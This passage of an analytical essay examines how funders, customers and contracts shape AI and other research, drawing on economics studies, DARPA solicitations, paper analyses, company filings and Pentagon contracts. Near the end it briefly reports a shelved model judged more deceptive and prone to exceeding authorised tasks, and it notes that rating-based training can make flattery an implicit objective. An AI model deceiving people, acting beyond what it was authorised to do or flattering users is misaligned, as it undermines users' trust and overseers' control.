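The open competitions attracted different firms from the specified ones. Nearly 10 per cent of their applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2 per cent, and more of them were based around San Francisco, Boston and New York. These firms might have made good use of any award, and the cutoff method cannot rule this out because it compares winners with losers in the same competition.

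Howell and colleagues therefore looked only at the specified competitions, some of which were looser than others. A program converted each proposal's summary into a list of numbers based on its words, so that proposals on similar subjects had similar lists. For each competition, they calculated an average list and measured how closely each proposal matched it. If the closeness varied widely, firms had offered a wide range of ideas, so the researchers counted the topic as less specific.

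They then used 19,494 proposals from 2003 to 2019 to compare the least specific third of topics with the rest, judging specificity by how varied the proposals for each topic were. Winning lowered the chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points in the more specific topics. The effect was 7.4 points higher, and therefore positive, in the least specific third. There were similar differences for highly cited and highly original patents, but the evidence on defence contracts was weaker, and venture capital showed no clear difference. The variety of proposals may not reflect how specific a call was, since a call on a new subject might attract varied proposals however tightly the Air Force worded it.

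Another check used 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before 2018 and later entered an open one. Winning the open award raised their chance of a defence contract by 16.4 percentage points, although they were mostly established firms, the kind the old system attracted. The 2023 draft also found that the open competitions had larger effects than two other reforms that drew in start-ups but kept specific topics.

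Together these checks make it likely that the way the Air Force asked for proposals had its own effect. The open and specified competitions also differed in other ways, such as the share of proposals they funded (nearly half in the open ones and about a sixth in the specified ones), though the effect of winning did not depend on the number of applicants or winners. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success, but the finding that its traditional awards achieved so little reflects poorly on the Air Force.

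Both kinds of competition had the same funder and the same mission, so the comparison cannot show what a civil agency would have funded. It does suggest that detailed specifications are more limiting when the funder knows less. An official can ask for a better paint only after noticing that the paint is a problem. A tightly specified programme such as Strategic Computing also risked leaving out whatever its planners had not thought of.

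Earlier work by Howell allows a partial comparison with a civil funder, the Department of Energy, whose SBIR grants did increase innovation. The department's topics are much broader, for example "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies", and about half of its winners in 2019 had won nothing from it in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department. Either difference could explain the better results, even if the defence mission itself had no effect. But the Defense Department buys so much that a small firm can survive on its contracts alone, so its mission may contribute to firms' dependence on it.

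### The price of a new direction

The Air Force study measured what firms achieved, not whether they changed subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. The NIH, the American medical research funder, usually lets researchers propose their own projects, but it also publishes targeted calls on subjects it wants to encourage. Myers studied which scientists responded to these calls and found that even a small change of topic requires a lot of money.

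The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers considers one standard deviation, a statistical unit of spread, a small difference here. The figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract omits the estimate, so it is safer to treat it as a rough indication. According to the American Economic Association, a funding call's closeness to a scientist's existing work mattered much more in the decision to apply than the money on offer.

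Myers also asked what happened to the winners. At the NIH, a panel of specialists in one area of science scores applications that different disease institutes would fund from their own budgets. Two equally good proposals scored by the same panel can therefore have different chances of funding, because one institute has more money left that year. This works much like a cutoff, since the difference in funding is unrelated to the scientists' quality.

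Applicants who won funding in the targeted call published more than those who didn't, and their papers moved closer to the call's aims. Myers's summary for the London School of Economics, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), reports that both changes faded after four to five years. Most of these scientists presumably returned to roughly their earlier interests.

This is direct evidence against a lasting effect on individual scientists. It also gives some support to Forman's argument about selection, because an agency that finds it expensive to redirect scientists will do better to fund those already moving toward the subjects it wants studied. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued targeted calls, which may more than offset the extra cost. The study does not cover students who start their careers on a targeted grant and have no earlier subject to return to.

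Even when a funder chooses the subject, others may use the results for something else. A study of windfall money at the NIH found that half of the patents that resulted from the extra funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, according to Myers's teaching slides for the NBER, an American economics research organisation.

### When companies replace the government

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, arguing in part that companies were paying for more university research. Babina and colleagues start from this example and ask what happens to research when federal funding falls.

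Babina and colleagues used records of every person paid from a research grant at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, and linked them to patents, biomedical publications and tax data. They found 61 narrow federal programmes whose funding suddenly fell by at least 40 per cent and later recovered. They then compared about 1,300 researchers who depended on these programmes with 16,700 whose programmes had no such fall.

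The method subtracts the change in the unaffected researchers' results from the change in the affected researchers' results. If the affected researchers went from ten papers to eight while the others went from ten to eleven, the estimated effect of the cuts would be a loss of three papers. This assumes that both groups' results would have changed by the same amount without the cuts. The two groups had similar trends before the cuts, which supports the assumption. Start-up and patent activity in the wider economy did not change in response to the cuts, so the affected fields had probably not run out of promising ideas.

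Programme budgets recovered within three years, but the researchers' own federal funding stayed about 28 per cent lower on average. Normally, about 23 in 10,000 researchers joined a brand-new high-technology firm each year, which Babina and colleagues treat as founding one. After a cut, that number fell to about 5, while the number who obtained a patent each year rose from about 23 to 49. Publications fell by about 15 per cent on average. That estimate is uncertain, but the evidence for a fall in basic and highly cited papers is stronger.

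Babina and colleagues think that ownership explains the results better than a loss of money or a shift from basic to applied research. A loss of money alone should have reduced everything, but patents rose. A shift to applied research would explain the rise in patents but not the drop in start-ups, which also need applied ideas. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or build a company on them, while industry contracts give the sponsor broad rights. Of the patents owned by private firms, more than 40 per cent belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

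Private money replaced only part of the lost funding. It rose by 29 per cent in fields that usually attracted some, and by a smaller and statistically uncertain amount overall, while researchers' total funding fell by 14 per cent. The private category also includes charities, whose goals may be quite different from those of companies. Because the study measures a cut that was only partly replaced, some of the effects may come from the disruption. The ownership explanation is still convincing because the contracts contain terms that would produce such effects.

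A much larger withdrawal had longer effects. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) studied how military funding for American universities fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, around the time of the Mansfield Amendment. Young scientists with Defense Department money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Universities trained fewer PhDs, and the American lead narrowed in fields the department had driven. In the most affected areas, patents on defence technology that drew on science rose at first, then declined over the long run.

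These results are compatible with the quick fading that Myers found. A scientist can return to an old subject when a grant ends, but a university that stops training people in a field will have fewer specialists in it for decades. If a funder's mission has a lasting effect, it probably comes more from changing how many people enter a field than from changing the plans of those already in it.

### Applying the results to AI

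The finding about ownership probably applies best to AI. Companies that pay for AI research have the same reasons to control the results as companies that pay for medical research, and can use the same legal tools. The finding about the cost of changing direction is harder to apply. A computer scientist can often switch to a new dataset in an afternoon, whereas a biologist may need new animals and equipment. But a laboratory that has spent heavily on chips for one kind of model may find it very expensive to try another.

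The Air Force study comes closest to today's military AI. Anduril, which makes software and drones for the armed forces, got its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in further contracts by 2023. One case can't establish the award's effect, since a well-financed firm might have won government contracts another way. Frontier AI companies are also very different from firms that narrowly win or lose a $50,000 competition, and no cutoff separates those that raised billions from similar ones that did not.

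The larger gap is that none of the economists observed a system's objectives. They counted contracts, investments, patents and papers, and compared the topics of published work. Two firms could win the same contract and file the same number of patents while one trained its software to find as many targets as possible and the other trained it to avoid false alarms. The cutoff method could in principle detect such a difference if someone collected the systems later built by applicants just above and just below the cutoff and tested how those systems behaved.

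## Funding calls and research papers read in bulk

Several research groups have used software to sort thousands of documents, either funders' calls for proposals or AI papers, and then read the relevant ones closely. These texts record what people said they wanted from the work, which the economists' data did not, but they don't show what a finished system does.

### What the Defense Department asked for

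Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied the solicitations that the US Defense Department issued between 2007 and 2023. Suchman had criticized Strategic Computing in 1984. The team began with 46,175 solicitations from the federal government's grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. It then discarded the non-PDF files, mostly budgets and worksheets, which left 7,187 documents.

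The team used one program to search the documents by keyword and another to sort passages into 40 topics. A third grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which brought together successive years of the same funding programme. The team then read three long-running programmes of basic research, along with DARPA calls that mentioned AI on the battlefield. Because the team chose what to read and did not count how often anything occurred, the study can show that officials asked for something but not how typical the request was.

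Widder and colleagues describe the relationship between the department and researchers as "enlistment" that works in both directions. A researcher who wants a grant learns to describe problems as the department sees them, while the department builds its plans around what researchers promise. Enlistment is close to what Edwards called mutual orientation, but it puts more emphasis on recruitment and on how researchers justify taking part. The label "basic research" lets them think of their work as unrelated to war.

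An applicant could hardly keep up the illusion of autonomy that Forman described, because officials stated their selection criteria in the calls. In 2024 the department invited university scientists to apply for a fellowship for "blue sky" research with no particular product in mind, but it required the work to relate to long-term national security needs and listed training students for the defence workforce among the fellowship's aims. The Army's research office offered basic research money for laser sensing and suggested that the results could help to aim field artillery.

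Officials often justified new research with what Widder and colleagues call the "one small problem" caveat. They praised a method, named a limitation that kept it from working in realistic conditions, and offered money to remove that limitation. In 2011 they objected that game theory described "emotionless geniuses" instead of ordinary people, and in 2021 that reinforcement learning had beaten people at chess and Go but might not work on practical tasks. This argument justifies both past and further spending, and it steers general methods towards military conditions.

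But almost anyone who asks for research money writes this way. A cancer charity might praise a new drug and then offer a grant to find out why it fails in some patients. The team could have checked whether civil agencies use the formula as often, since nearly 37,000 of the solicitations it collected came from outside the Defense Department. Without that comparison, the caveat is good evidence of how funders argue, but only weak evidence of anything specific to military funders.

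### A camera for a checkpoint

The requests for particular systems are more revealing. In March 2010 DARPA published a call for its Mind's Eye programme. Most computer vision research at the time aimed to name the objects in a picture, but DARPA wanted unmanned ground vehicles to have a "smart camera" that could recognise actions. Its examples were a vehicle approaching a checkpoint and a person leaving a building.

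DARPA wanted the camera to learn each action from a few labelled examples and recognise it in new places. After watching one scene for a while, it should learn what was ordinary there and send a text message about anything of interest. It should also infer what it had not seen. If someone carried a box into a building and came out without it, the camera should infer that the box was probably still inside. The hardest task was prediction, for example that a boy walking towards a soldier with an object in his hands would presumably hand it over.

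A shop or a hospital might also want a camera that recognises actions, but it would probably not start from the example of a checkpoint. The examples rest on two design assumptions that funders rarely write down so plainly: that the people in view are strangers to the person receiving the alerts, and that unusual behaviour deserves attention.

The call does not show whether the assumption was built into a working camera. Widder and colleagues describe what DARPA hoped for but did not follow the contracts, and they say that doing so would deepen the research. In 2022 DARPA announced another programme for analysing images and video, this time with a human analyst teaching the machine as they worked together. This suggests that the camera proposed in 2010 could not do the analysis without a person.

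### Following the researchers

On methods, the calls give at least as much evidence that researchers influenced the funder as the reverse. During revisions of a 2013 call for social science, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then popular with computer scientists. A 2017 call mentioned deep learning, and a 2024 call was entirely about generative adversarial networks. Widder and colleagues write that techniques entered the calls shortly after they became prominent in academic work. Researchers had introduced generative adversarial networks ten years before the 2024 call, a longer gap than "shortly" suggests, but the research still came first.

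Deep learning is the best example because the department resisted it. Officials still complained of its "crippling fragility" in 2017 and 2018, years after AlexNet's success, and several calls prohibited applicants from using it. From about 2020, officials wrote as if its adoption were inevitable. One call cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, although no such car had got beyond trials in limited areas.

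A funder that forbids a method and later embraces it is following the field's choice of methods, but it can still ask for particular applications. For example, the Defense Department did not need to invent deep learning to request a camera to monitor a checkpoint.

### What influential papers say they value

There is no comparable archive of calls for corporate funding, so researchers have mostly studied the resulting papers. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues chose 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. For example, a sentence saying that a new method beat older ones counted as valuing performance.

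They marked more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89 per cent and efficiency in 84 per cent. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. About two-thirds mentioned no social need that the work might meet, and only two mentioned that it might do harm.

Such coding depends on judgement, so pairs of readers independently marked 40 per cent of the papers. They agreed 87 per cent of the time, but this figure overstates their consistency, because most values are absent from most papers and two readers will often agree that there is nothing to mark. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when readers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the values in each paper it was 0.45, which is moderate. The readers agreed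 much more closely on which values were most common overall, so the ranking is more reliable than the label on any single paper.

Among the papers that valued efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources. In most, efficiency meant that the method could handle larger models or more data with the same equipment. Birhane and colleagues argue that this favours organisations that already have large models and a lot of data. Valuing efficiency can therefore imply a goal of growth, even though the word sounds neutral.

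The share of papers with a corporate author or corporate funding rose from 45 per cent in 2008–09 to 79 per cent in 2018–19. Birhane and colleagues say this rise is consistent with values that concentrate power, and cite others who argue that companies caused the change.

The study's figures make it unlikely that companies were the source of the most common value, performance. More than half of the 2008–09 papers had no corporate tie, yet all but four papers in the entire sample stressed performance. Researchers without company money must have cared about it too, and DARPA's contests had encouraged them to do so long before. Researchers also write conference papers to persuade reviewers, and they may have no obvious reason to discuss justice in a proof about an algorithm.

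A better test would compare papers that have corporate ties with papers from the same year and subject that don't. Only about a fifth of the 2018–19 papers had no corporate ties, so the sample is too small for this comparison. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) used software to look for values in many more papers, but left the connection between those values and funding for future work.

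### Counting the companies

In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured what companies put into AI research and what they got out of it. They used job records for new PhDs, papers from ten leading conferences, lists of the largest models and results on 20 benchmarks. They summarise the figures in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, published by Brookings.

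| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs' jobs | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Conference papers, counting any with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Computing power helps explain the last two rows. In 2021, industry's models on the ImageNet test were on average 29 times as large as universities' models. Canada's public computing service could meet only about a fifth of academics' demand for the chips used to train models. American federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, roughly what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019.

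These figures show who could do the work, but not whether anyone changed their research as a result. In a Financial Times report excerpted in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, Ahmed said that many researchers the team spoke to had given up lines of research because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete. Companies did not have to forbid anything, because their spending raised the cost of competing and academics moved to questions they could afford. It would be useful to know which questions they dropped, since a university that cannot build a large language model may be leaving the same research to someone else.

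A newer study found a much smaller share of corporate funding. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funders thanked in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They classified the most frequent funders by hand and matched the rest against the resulting list of company names. Company-funded papers rose from 4 per cent of the total in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of all papers from 2018 to 2022.

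The two counts are compatible because a paper from a company's own laboratory may list no funding. Employees presumably seldom acknowledge their salary as funding. Gnewuch and Ruas call their figures a lower bound for this sort of reason. Around 2020, companies were acknowledged as funders of about one conference paper in ten and had an author on almost four in ten. Among the most cited papers, about eight in ten had some corporate tie. An argument about corporate influence can start from any of these numbers, so it matters which one the writer has chosen.

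Gnewuch and Ruas also found that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. They describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because it disproportionately cites other company-funded work. But the citation preference they report is only about 2 per cent, which is weak evidence of insularity.

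### Narrower research or a narrower choice of researchers

If companies shape what researchers study, company papers should cover different subjects from other papers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) on papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They used subject categories and vocabulary to identify the AI papers among 1.84 million articles. Software then sorted the words of the abstracts into topics, and they kept 557 topics.

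They measured diversity in several ways. The simplest considers how evenly papers are spread across topics. A field with a quarter of its papers on each of four topics is more diverse than one with 70 per cent on a single topic and 10 per cent on each of the others. Another measure also considers how different the topics are:

diversity = Σ (share of topic i × share of topic j × distance between i and j)

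Diversity is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. Suppose half of a field's papers are about recognising photographs and half about recognising video, and the distance between these topics is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random papers will be on different topics half the time, so diversity is 0.05. If the second half were about proving theorems, at a distance of 0.9 from recognising photographs, diversity would be 0.45.

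On both of these measures, AI research became more diverse after 2012, but its diversity stopped increasing in about 2017. The rise is hard to reconcile with the view that corporate money steadily narrowed the field, because companies' participation in AI research almost doubled during the decade. It also qualifies Koch and Peterson's finding that deep learning took over, because researchers could settle on one method and still apply it to a growing range of subjects.

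Company research looked narrower than the rest. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers that involved companies and 1,000 that did not, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. As one would largely expect of organisations that sell advertising, companies did more work on advertising, product recommendations and the chips that run neural networks, while universities did more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

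The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them using 18 versions of a calculation that allowed for how much each published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 versions, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. The narrowest organisations also included some leading universities, among them MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, the three that ARPA had built up in the 1960s. These universities collaborate a great deal with companies, which may have influenced them, or they may have pursued the same promising results.

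Selective hiring could produce the whole difference between research at companies and universities without changing what anyone studies. Suppose 30 of 100 academics work on recommending products, and a company hires 20 of those 30. Everyone in the company now studies recommendations, compared with 10 of the 80 people left in universities. The share in universities has fallen from 30% to 12.5%, even though the same 30 people are still studying the same subject.

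Myers's finding that scientists are expensive to redirect makes this explanation more plausible. Even if this explanation is correct, the company's mission would still matter. Bigger salaries and more computers may help those 20 people produce far more papers than they would have at a university. If they no longer teach, fewer students will learn from them. New students may also choose the subject because it leads to a job.

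Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies. If these researchers' topics changed after the move while the topics of similar colleagues who stayed did not, the employer would be a likely cause. Anderson and colleagues had already tracked individual authors in a similar way.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) ran into the same difficulty in a neighbouring field. It found that 49 per cent of the published research it examined had ties to industry. Those ties were more common than expected in research on people who share misinformation, and less common in research on how the platforms work. Social media companies have an interest in blaming their users instead of their products. But the study could not show that the money changed what anyone studied, since companies may have supported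 researchers who already thought users were the problem.

### From vision papers to surveillance patents

A 2025 study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues comes closer to showing what happens to research after publication. They linked more than 19,000 computer-vision papers to more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents grew fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

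To decide what counted as surveillance, the team first read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents. It then searched the remaining documents for words associated with surveillance, according to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covers a 2023 version of the study. Nature Asia reports that 90 per cent of the sampled papers and 86 per cent of the sampled patents extracted data about people, such as their faces, their everyday activities, or the homes and streets they were in.

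Extracting data about people is a much broader category than spying on them. A car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and a physiotherapist might use the same kind of program to measure how a patient walks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in its survey of papers from 2015 to 2019. It counted techniques, such as facial recognition, that someone could use to watch individuals or groups, and noted that people often use them for harmless purposes such as tagging friends in photographs. A fivefold rise in the number of papers may also partly reflect the growth of computer vision, so the share of papers linked to surveillance would be a better guide than the raw count.

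Kalluri and colleagues also noticed that authors tended to call people "objects". Myra Cheng, one of the team, told 404 Media that this wording makes it easier to separate research from its consequences for people. The practice is nearly the reverse of the relabelling at ARPA in the early 1970s. But "object detection" is also an ordinary technical term, and an author can use it out of habit without trying to hide anything.

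The study is good evidence that inventors used academic vision research for surveillance. It is much weaker evidence that funders wanted this, because a patent comes after the paper and usually belongs to someone else, whose purpose may differ from the funder's. For example, a student with a civil grant might publish a better way to find a person in a crowd, and a security company might patent a surveillance use for it years later.

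In its 2010 Mind's Eye call, DARPA asked for cameras that recognised people's actions, and ScienceBlog reports that "action" and "person" became characteristic words of this study's vision papers in the 2010s. This overlap doesn't show that the call influenced the papers, because neither team traced money from a call to a paper and then to a patent. Companies wanted to recognise people too, and Microsoft produced more of the papers linked to surveillance than any other organisation, by ScienceBlog's account.

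Someone could use the funding acknowledgements that Gnewuch and Ruas collected to compare papers on the same vision task from the same year, and check whether those with military or company money led to surveillance patents more often than those with civil grants. A difference would not rule out selection, but finding none would count against the funder's influence. The comparison would also miss some of the most relevant work because, as CSET points out, the published literature leaves out classified research and whatever companies keep to themselves. A funder with a strong interest in surveillance has good reason to keep its best results unpublished.

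## What contracts and design documents show about frontier AI

Historians waited decades for the letters and minutes from Whirlwind and Strategic Computing, but some of the equivalent documents for frontier AI are already public. Companies disclose their finances before they sell shares, publish rules for how their models should behave, and sometimes end up in lawsuits with their customers. Because these documents cover only a few years, they can show a funder's purpose being built into a system but not whether that purpose will remain after the funding ends.

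### Four predictions from the older cases

If the history is a good guide, a funder's mission should affect how developers measure a model and whom they expect to use it more than it affects the model's architecture. The Air Force and Canada's Translation Bureau wanted translations for different readers, but James Baker took the same mathematics from a codebreaking contractor to IBM. This prediction is wrong if models for different funders need different internal designs, or if an army and a bank want the same behaviour from an assistant.

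A funder's influence should also be strongest when it both writes the specification and buys the product, as Livermore did with the STAR-100. Evidence against this would include an investor that strongly shaped a system without asking for anything specific, or a supplier that rejected a military requirement and still made the sale.

A funder's influence on an AI system should persist after the funding ends because people reuse tests, data and tools, as they did with the Livermore Loops benchmark. This prediction is wrong if a company drops a customer's requirement when the contract ends but keeps using the tests it built to meet that requirement.

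Finally, stated missions can be expected to overstate a funder's real influence, because funders and developers both gain from relabelling work to fit the mission. Relabelling costs almost nothing, so the best evidence against this prediction would be a company that gave up a lot of money to serve its stated purpose.

A funder's influence is easy to confuse with that of a customer or regulator. An investor or grant-maker pays for development, a customer pays for a product or service to use, and a regulator sets conditions regardless of who pays. A government can do all three, and a single document may reflect more than one of these roles.

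### Investors' votes and customers' money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against both a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. The stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

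Anthropic's structure gives outside investors little control. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. A single share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Another class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, has almost no votes. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

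Customers have a different sort of power over Anthropic. However votes in the company are arranged, it needs their money to meet its spending commitments. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reported that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that the company had promised to spend about $895 billion in future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Anthropic has a large reserve, $131 billion by Mowshowitz's count, but it still has to sell far more AI than it does now.

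The pressure favours whatever customers buy in bulk, but it is hard to connect to a particular research decision. Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot do this. Investors would like the growth, customers would like the better models, and Anthropic's founders have long argued that developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Any one of these motives would be enough to explain the plan, so we cannot tell from the plan alone which one led to it.

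Mowshowitz also noticed that the filing hardly mentions the risk of AI destroying humanity, and thought it played down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. ARPA's staff added military purposes to proposals for Congress, whereas Anthropic seems to have made an unusual mission sound more ordinary for investors. If so, relabelling can hide a mission as well as exaggerate one, and a filing for investors is a poor guide to what the engineers are trying to do.

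### Rules for the assistant

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. The companies use them in post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant.

Both documents rank instructions by who gives them. The developer's rules come first, then instructions from a business that builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. Anthropic calls such a business an "operator" and compares its instructions to those of a fairly trusted employer. A furniture shop can therefore tell the assistant to discuss only furniture, and a shopper who asks for help with homework cannot override that restriction.

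This ranking reflects the design assumption that one person may pay for the conversation and another may have it, which Whirlwind's engineers never needed. The ranking suits companies whose customers are other companies. But an army would also want a commander's instructions to outrank a soldier's, so the ranking might have looked similar under a military funder.

The same documents rule out some things that a profit motive would encourage. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue revenue for the company as a goal. Anthropic does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, or to hold people's attention except as a trusted friend might. These statements make it harder for either company to defend a model that pushes the company's products, but they are weak evidence about the models, because training can reward an aim that the designers have rejected. For example,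 if people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, flattery becomes an implicit objective.

Anthropic's constitution applies only to its general models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Those specialised models are a better place to look for a customer's influence.

### Advertisements and agents that shop

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised that the ads would be separate from ChatGPT's answers and would not affect them. A month later Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, arguing that an assistant paid for by advertisers would have a reason to steer people.

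OpenAI's decision to accept advertising and Anthropic's decision to refuse it both fit the companies' customers. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing, and advertisers can cover the cost of serving them. Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, so it gave up less by refusing ads.

Advertising matters for design because it changes which answers a company has reason to count as successes. If someone asks whether to replace a pair of boots with a loose sole, advice to glue the sole may satisfy the user but earns an advertiser nothing. A company funded by subscriptions has some reason to count that answer as a success, while one that measures clicks on advertisements does not. If OpenAI keeps its promise, advertising will affect only what appears around the answer. Meta went further in one respect. In October 2025 it told users that it would soon use their conversations with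 its assistant to choose the advertisements they saw, which makes each conversation a record of what the user might buy, whatever the assistant says.

Personal agents act on these wishes directly. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and the company opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

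Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertisers and OpenAI earns much of its revenue from subscribers, yet both built shopping agents. The source of revenue evidently did not determine whether they built one, but it could still affect which shop an agent tries first, how long it looks for a lower price, and whether it suggests buying nothing. A developer that scored its agent on completed purchases would be training it to spend. The best evidence of such an influence would be an agreement with a retailer or an internal scoring rule, the equivalent of Livermore's test for the STAR-100, because a product's ability to buy things is not enough to show it.

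Commercial pressure does not always determine whether a company releases a model. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

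A company interested only in the next quarter's sales might have released the model, but caution also made commercial sense because few customers want an agent with access to their bank account to exceed its instructions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests that the decision delayed the company by weeks and did not lose it a market. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a launch, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when safety and revenue conflict for years.

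### What the Pentagon bought

The Defense Department was once the main funder of American AI, but it is now mostly a customer. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO 2025). Spread evenly over two years, the maximum is $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even a company that received the full amount could hardly depend on it the way Carnegie Mellon once depended on ARPA.

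Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, explains that the department has to court such companies because industry pays for most AI and develops it for civilian uses. Bowne surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at AI firms, and found that they considered the department an attractive customer despite its contract rules. They preferred agreements that both sides could negotiate and revise over fixed requirements. That preference is consistent with the Air Force study, in which open competitions led to more contracts than specified ones.

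The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were loosely worded. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, a news organisation, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials blacked out much of the text. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". This wording is broad enough to cover software as ordinary as a spreadsheet, so on its own it is almost useless for tracing how a funder's mission shapes a system's design.

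One clause makes the suppliers advisers to their customer. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", partly so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, doubts that the companies can foresee these risks as well as the contracts assume. Even if she is right, a company that tells a buyer what to fear will affect what the buyer orders next, so the companies are being paid for a form of mutual orientation. Forrester's group did much the same for the Navy in 1948, though its contract didn't require it.

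### The right to refuse

The most specific military request in the papers is for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that this request appeared in an expanded version of OpenAI's contract.

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. If an ordinary model declines 60 of 1,000 requests and a military version declines 5, the rate falls from 6 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The measure is crude because, like a count of wrong words in speech recognition, it gives every case equal weight. Refusing to summarise a report because it mentions explosives counts the same as refusing to help with an unlawful killing, although a careful officer would want to prevent only the first refusal.

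OpenAI says that the department proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement leaves it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI.

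In both accounts, military officials wanted a measure of success that an ordinary consumer product would not have, which fits the prediction about measures. But if OpenAI's account is right, a supplier rejected an explicit specification and kept the customer. That is evidence against the view that a funder's influence is strongest where it specifies and buys. A company with many other customers can refuse a customer's demands more easily than a contractor with only one.

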